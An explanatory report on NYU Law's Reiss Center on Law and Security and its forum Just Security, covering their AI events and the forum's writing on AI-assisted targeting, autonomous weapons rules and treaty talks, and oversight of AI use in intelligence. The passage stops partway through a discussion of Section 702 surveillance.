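# NYU's Reiss Center on Law and Security and its work on AI and national security

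## What are the Reiss Center and Just Security, and what does each do on AI?

The Reiss Center on Law and Security is a research institute at New York University School of Law. It studies American national security law, including when a president may use military force, what intelligence agencies may do, and how Congress and the courts check both. The center also houses Just Security, an online forum where academics, former officials, human rights lawyers and other specialists write about law, rights and national security.

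The Reiss Center and Just Security share a director and some writers and students, so readers easily confuse them. Their work on artificial intelligence (AI) differs a great deal. The center has held a handful of AI events under its own name since 2021. Just Security has published hundreds of pieces at least partly about AI, and each gives the view of whoever signed it.

### The center

The center opened in 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks, as the Center on Law and Security. The historian Karen Greenberg was its founding executive director and stayed until 2011. Her books from those years cover torture, Guantánamo and the courts' role in the "war on terror", and give a fair idea of the center's early purpose. She later founded a national security center at Fordham University's law school and returned to NYU as a fellow in 2025.

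In October 2018, in connection with a gift, the law school renamed the center after the family of Richard "Rick" Reiss Jr. and his wife, Bonnie Feldman Reiss, both 1969 graduates of the school. NYU Law's *Supporter Spotlight* (2019) describes the gift as an endowment but doesn't give the amount. Rick Reiss worked in investment, spending nearly 20 years as a managing partner of Cumberland Associates, and co-founded several companies, including the restaurant chain O'Charley's. As of 2019 he also chaired the center's board of advisors. Bonnie Reiss, who died in 2017, practiced law at the Federal Trade Commission and in business.

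The center marked its renaming and relaunch on October 22, 2018 with a day-long conference on alliances, elections and disinformation. NYU Law's *At a Reiss Center on Law and Security conference* introduced a new executive director, Rachel Goldbrenner, a 2008 graduate who had held foreign policy posts in the Obama administration. She still runs the center. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Team* page also lists six faculty co-directors, all professors at the law school: David Golove, Ryan Goodman, Stephen Holmes, Trevor Morrison, Samuel Rascoff and Andrew Weissmann. Morrison was the law school's dean at the time of the relaunch. Weissmann, a former general counsel of the FBI and a lead prosecutor in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation, became a co-director in 2024. The page also lists two other staff members.

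With so few people, the center depends heavily on its fellows. Most are former senior officials who write, give interviews, speak at events and mentor students. The center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) names five who arrived that year, including Lisa Monaco, a former deputy attorney general, and Nicholas Rasmussen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center. The center also selects second- and third-year law students by competition to be paid Student Scholars. They do research for fellows and for the center's publications, travel to Washington to meet officials, and work as staff editors at Just Security. In 2025 they helped build the forum's tracker of lawsuits against the Trump administration and its timeline of American strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs.

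The center specializes in war powers. Its signature project collects the reports that presidents send Congress under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on committing American forces to hostilities. By the end of 2025, the collection held more than 125 reports due within 48 hours of a deployment and more than 80 periodic reports. AI appears in one sentence of the center's annual review, about events with "leading thinkers on integrating AI and the latest technologies into national security."

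### Just Security

Goodman and Steve Vladeck, then a law professor at American University, launched Just Security with a board of editors in September 2013. It was first based at another NYU institute, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which Goodman co-chaired. ABA Journal's *Just Security* entry lists him and Vladeck as the first editors-in-chief. Orey's *Broadening the Conversation* (2022) is the fullest history of the forum, though a friendly one, since Orey is the law school's public affairs director. Goodman told him the main aim was to "broaden the conversation" about national security, which in 2013 was largely about drones. Human rights scholars used the new site to question whether American strikes were legal. Harold Koh, until recently the State Department's top lawyer, credited President Obama with clarifying the standards but asked for more openness.

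The forum moved to the Reiss Center with the 2018 relaunch. Tess Bridgeman, a former Obama White House lawyer and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, became co-editor-in-chief with Goodman in 2020.

Some articles begin as the editors' ideas, and others come from outside writers. Orey follows the forum's coverage of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 most closely. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at the forum, was already drafting a mock intelligence briefing on Vladimir Putin's thinking, meant to help deter an attack. After Russia invaded, the piece became one about how to respond. A few days later Chile Eboe-Osuji, a former president of the International Criminal Court, approached the forum with an opinion article, and the editors quickly published both. They ran more than 20 pieces on the war within two weeks. At that time the forum had two full-time editors,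 a managing editor and a senior editor in Washington, and its part-time editors included 21 students from NYU and Yale. The editors also plan themed series, publish trackers and document comparisons, and seek out writers from countries that American policy affects.

Donations pay for Just Security. The law school collects them as the forum's "institutional host", and according to *Meet the Moment*, an appeal to readers, every dollar goes to the forum, which has no paywall, subscriptions or advertisements. In another appeal, Just Security said that it took no corporate or government money. That would rule out funding from AI companies, but the appeals do not list donors. A further appeal said that the authors, the board of editors and the two editors-in-chief write for free, so donations go to staff, production and distribution.

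### What "editorially independent" can mean

The Reiss Center on Law and Security and *Just Security* both describe *Just Security* as "editorially-independent." The center's page on the forum says so in the same sentence that notes that Goodman, one of the center's co-directors, helped found it. He is still its editor-in-chief. Bridgeman also holds positions at both. *Senior Fellow and Visiting Scholar Tess Bridgeman participates in an expert discussion* (Kozak, 2024), about her talk on military AI at a summit in South Korea in September 2024, lists her under her titles at the center.

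The phrase most plausibly means that the center, as an institution, has no say over what the forum prints, much as a university does not direct what a professor writes. It cannot mean that different people are in charge. The site's disclaimer, as reproduced in Policy Commons' *Just Security* entry, attributes views to "their individual authors writing in their personal capacity only", and not to the editors or to any institution.

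Although the disclaimer establishes who is responsible for published opinions, Goodman and Bridgeman plainly have a great deal of influence over which opinions are published. They do not seem to require articles on AI to take a particular position. In 2024 the forum published an article in which Keegan McBride and Dean Ball argued that America has to win the worldwide race in open-source AI. In October 2026 it published Ben Vagle's "Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap", which disputes the idea that pacing U.S. AI development would let China win the race. An article on the site is weak evidence of what Goodman or Bridgeman thinks, and no evidence of a position held by the Reiss Center.

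### The center's own AI events

The largest was an online symposium in the fall of 2021, *Security, Privacy, and Innovation*. The center organized it with Just Security, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that had published its final report that March. The center's *Security, Privacy, and Innovation* (2021) page gives the program, and Just Security's *Symposium Recap* (2021) summarizes what the speakers said.

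The September 17 session covered surveillance and "digital authoritarianism". Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard moderated, and the speakers were Olufunmilayo Arewa, Chinmayi Arun, Ronald Deibert and Eileen Donahoe. Donahoe, a former ambassador, feared that China's way of governing through data would spread because democracies had "failed to provide a compelling alternative". Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, wanted democracies to start by tightening oversight of surveillance by their own agencies and companies.

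A week later, on September 24, Glenn Gerstell, Aziz Huq and Riana Pfefferkorn discussed the US Constitution in a panel moderated by Julie Owono. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that the Equal Protection Clause forbids only intentional discrimination by the government, while biased AI systems mostly result from negligence. People whom a system misidentifies because of their race or sex may therefore have no constitutional claim. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, found the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, almost as unhelpful because the leading Supreme Court case, *Carpenter v. United States*, offers little guidance on how much data the government may collect. The panel favored legislation. Huq wanted a federal AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration but saw no political will to create one.

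The last session, on October 1, was about patents. The commission's final report had listed patent eligibility among the issues for national strategy. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2012 and 2014, had made it harder to patent anything that resembles an abstract idea, and examiners often see AI inventions as abstract ideas. Andrei Iancu, a former director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, argued that the uncertainty discouraged investment and helped China. David Jones of the High Tech Inventors Alliance replied that companies had spent more on research after the 2014 decision because they could no longer rely on weak patents. On the second panel that day, Laura Sheridan, who heads patent policy at Google, said that, contrary to the commission's report, AI patenting was "flourishing". The other speakers were Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the appeals court that hears patent cases,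 Ryan Abbott, Drew Hirshfeld and Hans Sauer. Ruth Okediji and Kristen Osenga moderated.

The center's later events were smaller, and AI was often a side topic:

- On July 9, 2024 Camille Stewart Gloster, who had just left the White House as a deputy national cyber director, spoke online with Judith Germano, a senior fellow at the center. The subject was cybersecurity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in the background and on the reading list of the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Fireside Chat* (2024).
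- On December 2, 2024 Germano interviewed Jen Easterly, then director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Fireside Chat with Jen Easterly* (2024) had AI and national security as one of its three topics.
- On October 20, 2025 Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia discussed her book *The Double Black Box* with Beth George, a former acting general counsel of the Defense Department and a fellow at the center. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *The Double Black Box* (2025) was wholly about AI: Deeks argues that AI makes national security decisions, which are already secret, harder still to hold to account.
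- On November 13 and 14, 2025 the center co-sponsored the American Bar Association's yearly conference on national security law. The theme of the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *35th Annual Review of National Security Law CLE Conference* (2025) was technology.

Practicing lawyers were a large part of the intended audience. The symposium and the talks with Stewart Gloster and Deeks counted toward the continuing education New York requires of its lawyers.

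NYU's Center for Cybersecurity, which co-hosted both 2024 talks, is a joint venture of the law and engineering schools and is separate from the Reiss Center. The cybersecurity center and the law school, rather than the Reiss Center, held a larger AI conference in November 2023, though Rascoff and Germano of the Reiss Center moderated panels there, as NYU Law reported.

### The forum's AI coverage

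Just Security announced an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative (the AIET Initiative) on January 6, 2025, to study how new technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. Rosen became its first director. Its first project was a speaker series with the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, meant to get officials, companies and academics talking to each other.

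Rosen spent a decade in the US government, including time at the National Security Council and in the vice president's office, before she joined Just Security in 2021. There she wrote about drones, AI and civilian harm in Gaza, and in October 2023 she introduced a symposium on AI governance. She also advised the American and British governments on international AI rules and represented Just Security at the 2024 Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in South Korea.

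In the initiative's first six months, Rosen recapped the Paris AI summit on the forum's podcast, talked to Joshua Geltzer about the new Trump administration's AI strategy, and interviewed Easterly. The series with Oxford featured David Koh, Singapore's chief of cybersecurity. Articles under the initiative's label covered a proposed federal ban on state AI laws and the threat quantum computers pose to military encryption.

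After that, the initiative's name seems to have fallen out of use. Just Security's podcast *A Conversation with Jen Easterly* (June 10, 2025) still introduced Rosen as the initiative's director. In June 2026, that podcast was still first of the 19 items on Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* page. By October 2026, Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page described her as an executive editor of the forum and executive director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, and did not mention the initiative. This doesn't prove that the forum has closed the initiative, but the forum's AI work has clearly continued without the name. Just Security's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence Series* (2026), which began on September 28, is about what should happen once AI has done real harm. Owono, the moderator from 2021, wrote its opening article.

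Most of this writing is easiest to find through the AI archive, a public catalog that Just Security sorts by subject for policymakers, researchers and general readers. The oldest entry, from August 2020, is about surveillance in the United States. The newest entry in a late November 2026 copy of the archive is a set of questions for Congress about AI in military targeting. Other entries cover subjects including export controls, deepfakes, border technology, elections and autonomous weapons. Some of the center's directors and fellows also write about AI for Just Security. Goodman and Weissmann, for example, co-wrote an article on AI and surveillance law in March 2026. On August 13, 2026, Just Security added a syllabus supplement, a selection of its 2025 and 2026 articles on AI, emerging technology and national security for teachers to use alongside a law school casebook.

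The number of articles on the AI page in Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* category has risen fast. The page listed 89 articles on April 30, 2025, 111 in November 2025, and 206 in mid-August 2026. That is an increase of 22 in about half a year, then 95 in roughly the next nine months.

These figures cover one category, whose boundaries may have changed over time. They are also imprecise, because the 111 included the archive page itself and a general interview with Senator Elissa Slotkin about national security. Just Security's broader tag, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, had 397 items in early October 2026. Still, relabeling can't account for the whole rise, because the archive dates each article. It has five from 2022, 23 from 2023, and more than 70 from the first ten months of 2026.

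## What have its authors argued about AI in war?

Just Security's articles on AI in war are mostly about targeting software, which helps people choose targets, and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The writers on targeting software have mainly been responding to the wars in Gaza and Iran. Those on autonomous weapons have been following talks in Geneva that began more than ten years ago.

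### Targeting in Gaza

In Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* (December 15, 2023), Brianna Rosen argued that AI was probably one reason Israel was killing so many civilians in Gaza, and one that few people had discussed. The war was then ten weeks old, and more than 18,000 Palestinians were dead. Yagil Levy, an Israeli professor, had calculated that civilians made up more than 60 percent of the dead, compared with 30 to 40 percent in Israel's campaigns since 2012. Rosen also listed several causes unrelated to AI: Hamas hides among civilians, Israel had reportedly loosened its rules on which targets justified a risk to civilians, and nearly half of Israel's munitions were unguided.

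Much of Rosen's evidence came from Israel itself. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had confirmed using a system called Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace", and boasted of completing more than 12,000 targets in 27 days. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until January 2023, had told an interviewer that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them. According to one report Rosen cited, Gospel draws on intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images, drone video and facial recognition databases. She also described Wolf Pack, a database with photographs, family histories and a security rating for nearly every Palestinian. Military checkpoints and an app on soldiers' phones supply its data. Rosen showed that data of this kind could be used in a targeting system, but not that Wolf Pack's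 data is.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. It forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and it requires precautions, such as verifying that a target is lawful. Rosen worried most about verification. When targets arrive faster, reviewers have less time for each. Tal Mimran, who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that such reviews become "more and more constrained". People in a crisis also tend to accept a machine's output. AI also makes the list of targets longer. In past wars Israel would run out of targets, but with AI it could go after junior militants whose deaths made little military difference.

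Rosen also suspected that the software was learning from lopsided data. She cited a 2021 report by the think tank JINSA, which found that Israel had not kept records of the targets its analysts rejected. Developers therefore had plenty of examples of militants' behavior but none of rejected targets.

All this is good evidence that AI sped up the bombing, but much weaker evidence that it made the bombing less accurate, since an army that finds targets faster can also assign more people to check them. Rosen acknowledged that the public cannot test classified programs. She ends her article with twelve questions, several of them about the missing facts, including how long operators spend on each target and how often the systems are wrong. Her main recommendation is that armies use the time AI saves to pause, review targets more carefully and consider alternatives, which is good advice whether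 or not AI made the bombing less accurate.

Israeli officials gave nearly the opposite account. They said AI produced better estimates of civilian harm and fewer targeting errors, and that Israel had set the "gold standard" for urban warfare. An IDF spokesperson called a ratio of two dead civilians for every militant "tremendously positive". Rosen answered that the ratio was worse than in comparable recent wars, and also quoted an IDF spokesperson as saying that "the emphasis is on damage, not precision."

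Responsible Statecraft recounted in 2024 that reporters had described a system called Lavender, which scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Soldiers then feed its results to another tool, "Where's Daddy", which alerts them when a suspect comes home. The IDF said *+972 Magazine*, which had revealed Gospel's role in choosing houses to bomb, exaggerated the importance of Gospel and Lavender. A 2024 Human Rights Watch report, summarized in Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025), warned that Israel's tools seemed to rest on speculative assumptions and could lead to violations of the laws of war. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use the Gaza systems to look for gaps in the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They argue that commanders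 should be criminally responsible for how their forces use AI to select targets.

Rosen was therefore right that AI played a large part in choosing targets. Nobody appears to have worked out how many of the deaths were caused by AI rather than by looser rules and unguided bombs.

### A legal argument about emblems

Michael Loftus argued more narrowly in *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (Just Security, April 1, 2026) that the United States is breaking the law by not checking whether its targeting algorithms recognize the red cross and similar emblems.

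He relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects with that protection, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime.

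Loftus then wrote that developers train the algorithms mainly to spot threats, using data that comes mostly from combat. Emblems seem to be missing from that data or treated as background noise. Aid workers can also look a lot like soldiers because they travel in convoys and armored vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk to armed groups to avoid being hit. Yet the Pentagon has no specific requirement to test whether an algorithm can recognize them. Loftus concluded that because such a test is feasible, leaving it out falls short of Article 57.

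He wanted a pass/fail test that an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would have to certify that it had been validated for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would help set standards for training data, and Congress would make the Pentagon disclose when a targeting algorithm had a part in harming civilians.

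A government lawyer could dispute the legal claim in at least two ways. First, the United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I. Loftus also cited customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but the lawyer could then dispute what custom requires. Second, Article 57 governs how forces conduct operations and attacks, and doesn't mention laboratory tests. A commander who verifies a target by other means may have complied even if the software cannot tell an ambulance from a truck. The claim is strongest where the commander relies on the software's recommendation and does little else to verify the target.

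A bigger problem is that Loftus's examples don't appear to involve any of the three emblems. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, and nine other civilians. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three girls near the Lebanese border after someone had loaded water into their car. Loftus thought that software looking for car bombs might have flagged both cars, but he conceded that outsiders can't know how the attackers chose them. He did not suggest that either car carried an emblem. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel hit in April 2024 did carry the charity's markings, but those are not one of the three emblems. His proposed standards for recognizing aid groups might have helped there, but the pass/fail test would not have.

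Loftus's most recent example was the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that at least 165 schoolgirls were killed. According to *The New York Times*, internal American inquiries found that the school had been mistaken for a military base because of outdated data, and blamed human error rather than the technology. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it brought that intelligence into operations faster and left fewer chances to check it. This argument would help Loftus more than his own examples do, but an emblem test would not solve that problem either.

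Loftus anticipated the objection that fighters will paint red crosses on their trucks, and answered that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians. *A next generation protective emblem*, a technical paper on markings that machines could detect, also treats misuse as a serious risk. Its practical reason for the work is that operators often launch autonomous weapons from too far away to see any emblem at the point of impact. Loftus's idea is sensible and probably cheap as a proposal for testing, but his claim that the law already requires it is harder to defend.

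### Who controls an autonomous weapon?

Diplomats and campaigners have long debated whether autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (October 16, 2025), Lena Trabucco argued that the operator people tend to picture, with a finger over an abort button, in some ways has the least control of anyone involved. Operators get tired and overloaded, tend to trust the machine, and may have to keep up with decisions made at machine speed.

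Trabucco argued that the important decisions come before an operator uses the weapon. Engineers select the training data and design the operator's screen. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may keep misidentifying targets whatever the operator does. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can confine it to a certain area, period or type of target. Trabucco therefore wanted lawyers involved during design. Commanders would need to understand how the weapon is likely to fail, but they would not have to learn to code, just as they need not know the physics of a bullet.

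In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 24, 2026), Noah Tan focused on the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. On June 5 the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

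Tan showed how that second phrase can fail. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones after a formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes ago. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one, the software is deciding which tanks belonged to the original group, and the weapon has arguably become autonomous in midair. If a strike then breaks the law, it's unclear whether the commander who approved the first target is responsible.

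Trabucco's approach would lead to a different answer. The commander chose the enemy formation and could have limited the search area and flight time, so the operation already involves a good deal of human judgment. This view seems to me closer to how such weapons work, but it has a drawback.

When many people each make part of the judgment, it is harder to say who should answer for a bad attack, and Trabucco herself wrote that no single actor bears all the responsibility. Tan's clearer categories would at least show when a commander's approval no longer applies.

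The label also affects whether a weapon needs an extra review before development. According to an article in *Lawfare*, the directive bans no weapon and only sets out which systems need that review. A loose reading of "specific target group" could let a weapon avoid it. Tan took the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though he noted that the Pentagon has never said so directly. If the *Lawfare* article is right, officials could choose to authorize such weapons without changing the directive.

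Better wording is of limited use because the same weapon can fall into different categories. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's definitions for this reason, arguing that many existing weapons meet several of them depending on their mode. Tan's own examples support this. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

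Tan also asked whether and how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. These agents aren't weapons, but they may shape an attack more than the drone that carries it out.

### The treaty talks

The main international forum on these weapons is a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2016, a Just Security preview of that year's conference correctly predicted that the parties would set up the group. Jessica Thibodeau, who served on the American delegation from 2022 to 2025, explained what was at stake in the group's latest session in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (August 31, 2026).

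The group was finishing a three-year mandate to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Every state had to consent to the wording. Most wanted a requirement of meaningful human control. The United States and others objected that the phrase meant different things to different governments, so the draft called for "human judgment and control" that need not be constant or direct. Thibodeau expected that if the session failed, states that wanted a treaty would take the talks elsewhere, perhaps to the UN General Assembly. She warned that rival forums could leave states following different rules and make it harder for allies to fight together.

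The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called it a breakthrough but found the new definition slippery. The draft Thibodeau quoted had covered weapons with "functionally integrated" components. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. Sari pointed out that in a modern network, any of several sensors might supply the data for a given strike. A sensor could then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and perhaps need a legal review, merely because it might contribute to an attack.

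In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

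A conference of the treaty's parties met in November to decide what to do next. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. On November 21, after a night of argument over a few words, the parties agreed to two more years of talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Thibodeau had set out what would follow from success or from failure, but this outcome was neither. Some observers are again suggesting a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent.

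Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have changed much in Gaza. Rosen noted in 2023 that Gospel would probably not be covered, because it isn't a weapon and isn't fully autonomous, since a person approves the targets.

### Summits and Congress

The REAIM summits on military AI partly fill that gap. The Netherlands and South Korea lead the summits, which have taken place three times since 2023. As Thibodeau explained, they cover military AI broadly, including software that generates targets or advises commanders. Countries can agree on the summits' outcome documents far more easily than on a treaty, but they can also ignore them more easily.

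Just Security has covered the summit series closely. After attending the 2024 summit, Rosen and Tess Bridgeman wrote "Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI: From Principles to Practice" (September 26, 2024). Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury also wrote about that summit, and in February 2026 they wrote about the third. Judging by the titles in Just Security's AI archive, its coverage has become less hopeful. Zena Assaad's March 6 article on "AI hype" at the 2026 summit is called "Artificial Urgency". In July Vestner and Cleobury described multilateral work on military AI as "at a crossroad".

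American law could bind the Pentagon on military AI sooner than any summit could. Thibodeau described bills in Congress that would require more human judgment when the risk to human life is greater, set design and testing standards, or prohibit some uses. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defense bill for 2027 also had provisions on autonomous weapons, including a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems and a rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. That phrase has much the same weakness as "meaningful human control", since someone still has to decide what it requires in a given attack.

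Two articles in the archive deal with Congress's role in protecting civilians from military AI. Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming Chappell examined the safeguards in the new bills on July 13, 2026. On November 2, Oona Hathaway, Max Pushkin and Kegan Strawn published a set of questions for Congress about AI in targeting. Rosen's Gaza article also ended with questions, but they were about Israel's systems. Loftus's disclosure rule would be a useful start in the United States, because Congress can't judge whether any safeguard works without knowing which strikes involved an algorithm.

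### Data centers and nuclear weapons

AI also gives armies new things to attack. In March 2026 Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt published a legal analysis of Iranian attacks on Amazon data centers. An object is usually a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies that test to the Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A data center that runs military intelligence or AI targeting could well qualify, but the public record does not show that these sites did. Article 57, which Loftus also relied on, requires an attacker to check before striking. An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate, which is difficult to judge when hospitals and banks may use the same servers as an army.

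Schmitt returned to the subject twice in October 2026. He and Klonowska wrote about the defender's duty to protect civilians, and nine days later he and Marko Milanovic examined how Russia and Ukraine have each justified treating data centers as military objectives. The defender's duty matters because governments and cloud companies decide where military data is stored. Storing it separately from civilian data, where feasible, would give an attacker less excuse for hitting both.

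The forum has published very little on AI and nuclear escalation. The closest article in the archive is Gavin Wilde's "The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions" (October 20, 2023), about how states signal their intentions and read each other's in an era of AI. The only article with "nuclear" in its title, by Michael Kelly and Craig Martin (May 2026), is about powering AI with nuclear energy.

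## What have its authors said about AI used in intelligence, immigration enforcement and elections?

American intelligence agencies disclose little about how they use AI, so Just Security's authors have often written about who could check those agencies, and most of them want stricter checks. The most prolific is Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute also at NYU's law school. She sits on Just Security's board of editors, and its AI archive lists 11 articles with her name on them.

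### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (Just Security, August 14, 2024), a preview of her 2025 book, former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks describes two "black boxes" that make national security agencies' use of AI hard to oversee. The first is national security decision-making. Classification hides it from the public, Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to follow it closely, and courts mostly defer to the president. The second is AI, because even a system's programmers often can't say why it made a particular recommendation. When an agency uses AI in secret, outsiders can't see the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it either.

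Deeks wanted Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI in national security through a law modeled on the one for covert action, or at least to require reports. Congress could also set up a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. Within the executive branch, lawyers would advise agencies before they settled on a system or its data, and several agencies would jointly review the riskiest tools. She also hoped for help from allies, state governments and technology companies, which have some leverage over the government's actions because it needs their information or infrastructure.

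In a review for *Lawfare*, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) accepted the book's diagnosis but had doubts about its remedies. The laws on covert action and war powers require the president to tell Congress about particular acts, such as sending troops abroad. An AI system that supports commanders may run around the clock, so Congress would first have to decide which of the system's outputs are worth reporting. Patel also questioned whether members and their staffs could evaluate what they received. She thought technology companies were unlikely to restrain the government because they were pressing it to adopt AI and warning against regulation.

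Later events partly support both of them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contract's ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance, which shows that a company can act as a check. But the Pentagon then moved to blacklist Anthropic. In May it announced deals with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks, as Patel recounted in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (July 21, 2026). Because the Pentagon has these alternatives, one company's refusal does little to constrain it.

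### Biden's memorandum and its replacement

Rules on AI have often exempted national security. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights exempted it, and the administration's later guidance for federal agencies did not cover national security systems. Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote three articles on the subject for Just Security. In December 2023, they argued that these "carve-outs" undermine AI regulation, and in April 2024 they called for transparency. Later that month, they proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that can see classified programs, as a model for outside oversight. That idea looked less promising after January 2025, when President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

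Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, tried to fill the gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, an accompanying framework regulated three kinds of use: prohibited, high-impact, and those affecting federal personnel. Agencies could not, for example, let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. High-impact uses, such as placing people on watchlists or deciding asylum claims, required extra safeguards, which agencies could waive.

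Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 25, 2024) gathered reactions from ten experts. Most welcomed the rules, but several doubted that they would hold. Patel and Toomey both faulted the ban on targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of rights such as free speech, because an agency can usually point to some other reason. Toomey added that people harmed by a faulty system would get neither notice nor redress. Deeks noted that agencies had to report to the president or the national security adviser but not to Congress. Brianna Rosen objected to letting intelligence agencies run their own waiver process and judge their own compliance. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that the limits might rule out useful applications while China ignored such limits.

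Patel ended her comment by warning that the documents might not survive a new administration. Trump rescinded them on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and criticizes its "ideological mandates". The new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" adds little to existing law. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to comply. Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a fuller policy.

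The experts had found weaknesses in NSM-25, but it was much more specific than its replacement. Trump needed only one sentence to cancel the memorandum, which is the best argument for Deeks's proposed statute.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. When an American emails one of those foreigners, the government gets that email too. The FBI can search the collected messages for information about Americans, again without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the program's procedures but doesn't choose its targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025. Patel wrote in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (July 22, 2026) that the court has found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, including searches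 for people arrested at protests.

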